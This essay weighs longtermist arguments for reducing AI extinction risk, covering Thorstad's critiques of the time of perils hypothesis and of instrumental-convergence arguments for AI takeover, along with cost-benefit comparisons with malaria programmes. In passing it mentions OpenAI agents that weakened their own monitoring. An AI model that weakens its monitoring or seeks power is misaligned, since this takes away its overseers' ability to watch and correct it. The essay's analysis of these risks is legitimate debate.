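People who worry about extinction often cite high estimates of the risk. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) lists several for this century, including 1 in 6, nearly 1 in 5, and 1 in 2 for the collapse of civilisation. David Thorstad, the philosopher in the headline, argues in *High risk, low reward* that such pessimism makes reducing the risk less valuable.

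The argument is easiest to see if the risk stays the same in every century. At 20 percent per century, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries. If people removed all of this century's risk, they could expect five. They would gain one century, because the danger would return in the next one and every one after that. More generally, a one-point cut in this century's risk is worth

0.01 × 100 years ÷ risk in each later century.

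| Risk in each later century | Value of a one-point cut now |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years |
| 1% | 100 years |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years |
| none for a billion years | 10 million years |

If each century is better than the last, all of these figures rise. But Bostrom's 10 million years depends on what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad thinks the evidence for this is weak. For humanity to have even a 1 percent chance of lasting a billion years, the average risk must be no more than about 1 in 2 million per century.

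AGI is one of the main reasons to believe the hypothesis. Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons, which might keep the world safe for a very long time. The longtermist case for AI safety therefore depends partly on high hopes for AI. Someone who expects AGI to spread slowly, like an ordinary technology, has less reason to think it will end the danger, and so less reason to think this century's choices will decide the next million years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe another route to safety, through rising wealth, but it takes more than a century and requires a very careful planner.

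The objection weakens the argument but does not defeat it. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the risk falls to 0.01 percent per century, and otherwise it stays at 20 percent. Cutting the risk by one percentage point now is still worth about 105 years on average, and 100 of those years come from the unlikely case where the risk falls. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), Thorstad finds that correcting three common errors lowers the value of reducing existential risk well below leading estimates, perhaps far enough to threaten the moral case for it.

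### Small chances and unknown effects

The last calculation multiplies a small probability by an enormous number to get a result that outweighs everything else, a kind of reasoning many people distrust. Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 people for certain or fund a project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction. If preventing extinction would save 100 trillion future people, the project saves 100 lives on average, so the donor should save the 1,000. If people spread to other planets and the number of future people is a thousand times larger, the project saves 100,000 on average, so the donor should fund it and let the 1,000 die. The decision depends on a guess about space settlement and on a probability that nobody could distinguish from zero.

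Loi and colleagues object to AI safety arguments partly on these grounds. One response is to ignore chances below some threshold, but if a million people each ignore a one-in-a-million chance of helping, nobody acts, although together they would probably have succeeded. The objection is also weaker for governments than for individual donors. AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power is 5 percent, which is not tiny, and a law on training runs might plausibly change it by a tenth of a percentage point.

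More fundamentally, we may not know whether an action helps or harms in the long run. Research that makes AI models more obedient also makes them easier to sell, which pays for stronger models. A pause might give researchers time, or it might hand the lead to a less careful country. We have specific reasons to expect each of these effects and no good way to weigh them, so they don't cancel out like random noise.

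Cowen answers such worries by recommending that people pursue benefits large enough to stand out from the uncertainty, which for him mostly means growth. But growth has the same problem if it might bring the end closer. This uncertainty is a stronger reason to doubt particular AI policies than to think the future doesn't matter. It favours actions that would help in many scenarios, such as building ways to verify an international agreement, over those that depend on one forecast of who will win a race.

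### Is an AI takeover likely enough?

Another way to resist the longtermist conclusion is to argue that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a common argument for expecting one. The argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will seek it, and in doing so may permanently take control from humanity. The idea that different goals lead to the same means is called instrumental convergence.

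Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this supports the rest of the argument. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if AI systems care so little about anything else that they would disempower everyone to get what they want. Examples of AI pursuing the wrong goal, such as a simulated gardener that put a bucket over its head so that it would see no dry tomatoes, mostly involve very simple systems. Language models understand far more about what people want. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons.

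He also criticises a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, the best plan is to keep options open, which usually means avoiding being switched off. Thorstad imagines replacing the "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep. By the same theorem, most agents would choose to go there and stay. Either this is an easy solution to the problem, or we can learn little about real agents by counting options. Training also doesn't assign rewards at random, so the agents that companies build may not behave like most possible agents.

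These are good reasons not to treat a takeover as the default outcome, but they don't show that the danger is small. GPT-4o's answers about what it would do are also weak evidence of what a more capable agent will do. The OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring were far from seeking world domination, but their behavior shows that understanding instructions doesn't guarantee following their intent. Thorstad's critique also doesn't address gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require AI to seek power.

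How much the critique matters depends on whose interests count. Suppose it persuades someone to lower their estimate of the risk from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. In Jones's calculation with ordinary discounting, 0.5 percent is below the break-even risk for both the substantial and the extreme gains of 2030, so they could go from rejecting the gamble to accepting it. But in a million-year future with no later dangers, removing a 0.5 percent risk is still worth a delay of about 5,000 years. A longtermist would have to share Thorstad's doubts about both takeover and the time of perils before their priorities changed much. Thorstad says that doubts about such threats may make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes.

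### Who decides for people who don't exist yet

Many people think present needs have a stronger claim, however large the total benefit to possible future people. A child who dies of malaria this year loses a life that has already begun, and her parents lose her, whereas a person who is never born has no life to lose and nobody to mourn them. On this view, a theory that lets the interests of possible people outweigh a sick child's is mistaken.

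The objection also has a democratic version. Possible people can't vote, so others have to speak for them, and in practice those others have often been a small group of philosophers, wealthy donors and technology companies. If their estimates of the far future can override what living citizens want, they have great power and little accountability, and nobody will be able to check whether they were right. The worry is greatest for measures that would be hard to undo, such as a worldwide surveillance system to stop people building AI.

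Longtermists can reply that democracies already protect people who can't vote, through constitutions, rules on nuclear waste and climate targets, and that these protections come from persuading voters. The democratic objection also counts against companies that rush towards AGI without the public's consent. It limits who may act on a judgment about which outcome is better, but it doesn't settle that judgment. If a majority understood the longtermist argument and still preferred to spend the money on hospitals, it would be hard to justify overruling them.

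Persuading them may be difficult. Herd (2024), in *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*, argues that most people barely care about possibilities even 20 years away, so arguments about the risks of AGI should focus on the near term. He suspects that many people who say AGI wouldn't kill anyone mainly think it won't arrive in their lifetimes. His advice is sensible if the risk is near, but if AGI is 60 years away, the near-term case for acting now is much weaker, and presenting it as strong would be misleading.

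### Risk reduction without longtermism

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can rank extinction risk highly even when it gives no weight to people who haven't been born. Jones's main estimates leave those people out and still support spending far more on AI safety than anyone spends now.

Whether this makes AI safety the best use of money depends on the alternatives. Charity evaluators commonly estimate that the best malaria programmes save a life for about $5,000, so $1 billion would save 200,000 people if the programmes could absorb that much. Counting only people alive now, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to lower the risk of extinction by 25 in a million to save as many lives on average. The US Department of Transportation values an American life at $14.2 million. By that standard, the same spending would be justified if it lowered the risk by only about 0.2 in a million, even counting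 only American lives. A $1 billion safety project that lowered the risk by 5 in a million would therefore be an excellent use of money for an American agency, but a donor who cares equally about everyone alive would do much better to fund malaria programmes.

Counting future people changes the donor's answer. If humanity would otherwise last a million years at its present size, the project would need to lower the risk by only about 2 in a billion to match the malaria programmes. If every later century carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, humanity can expect only a few more centuries, and the required reduction rises back to several in a million, which the project would still narrowly achieve.

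Longtermism matters most for how long people should be willing to wait. Someone who counts only the living might support a pause of a few years, but not a wait of two centuries, because everyone alive now would be dead before it ended.
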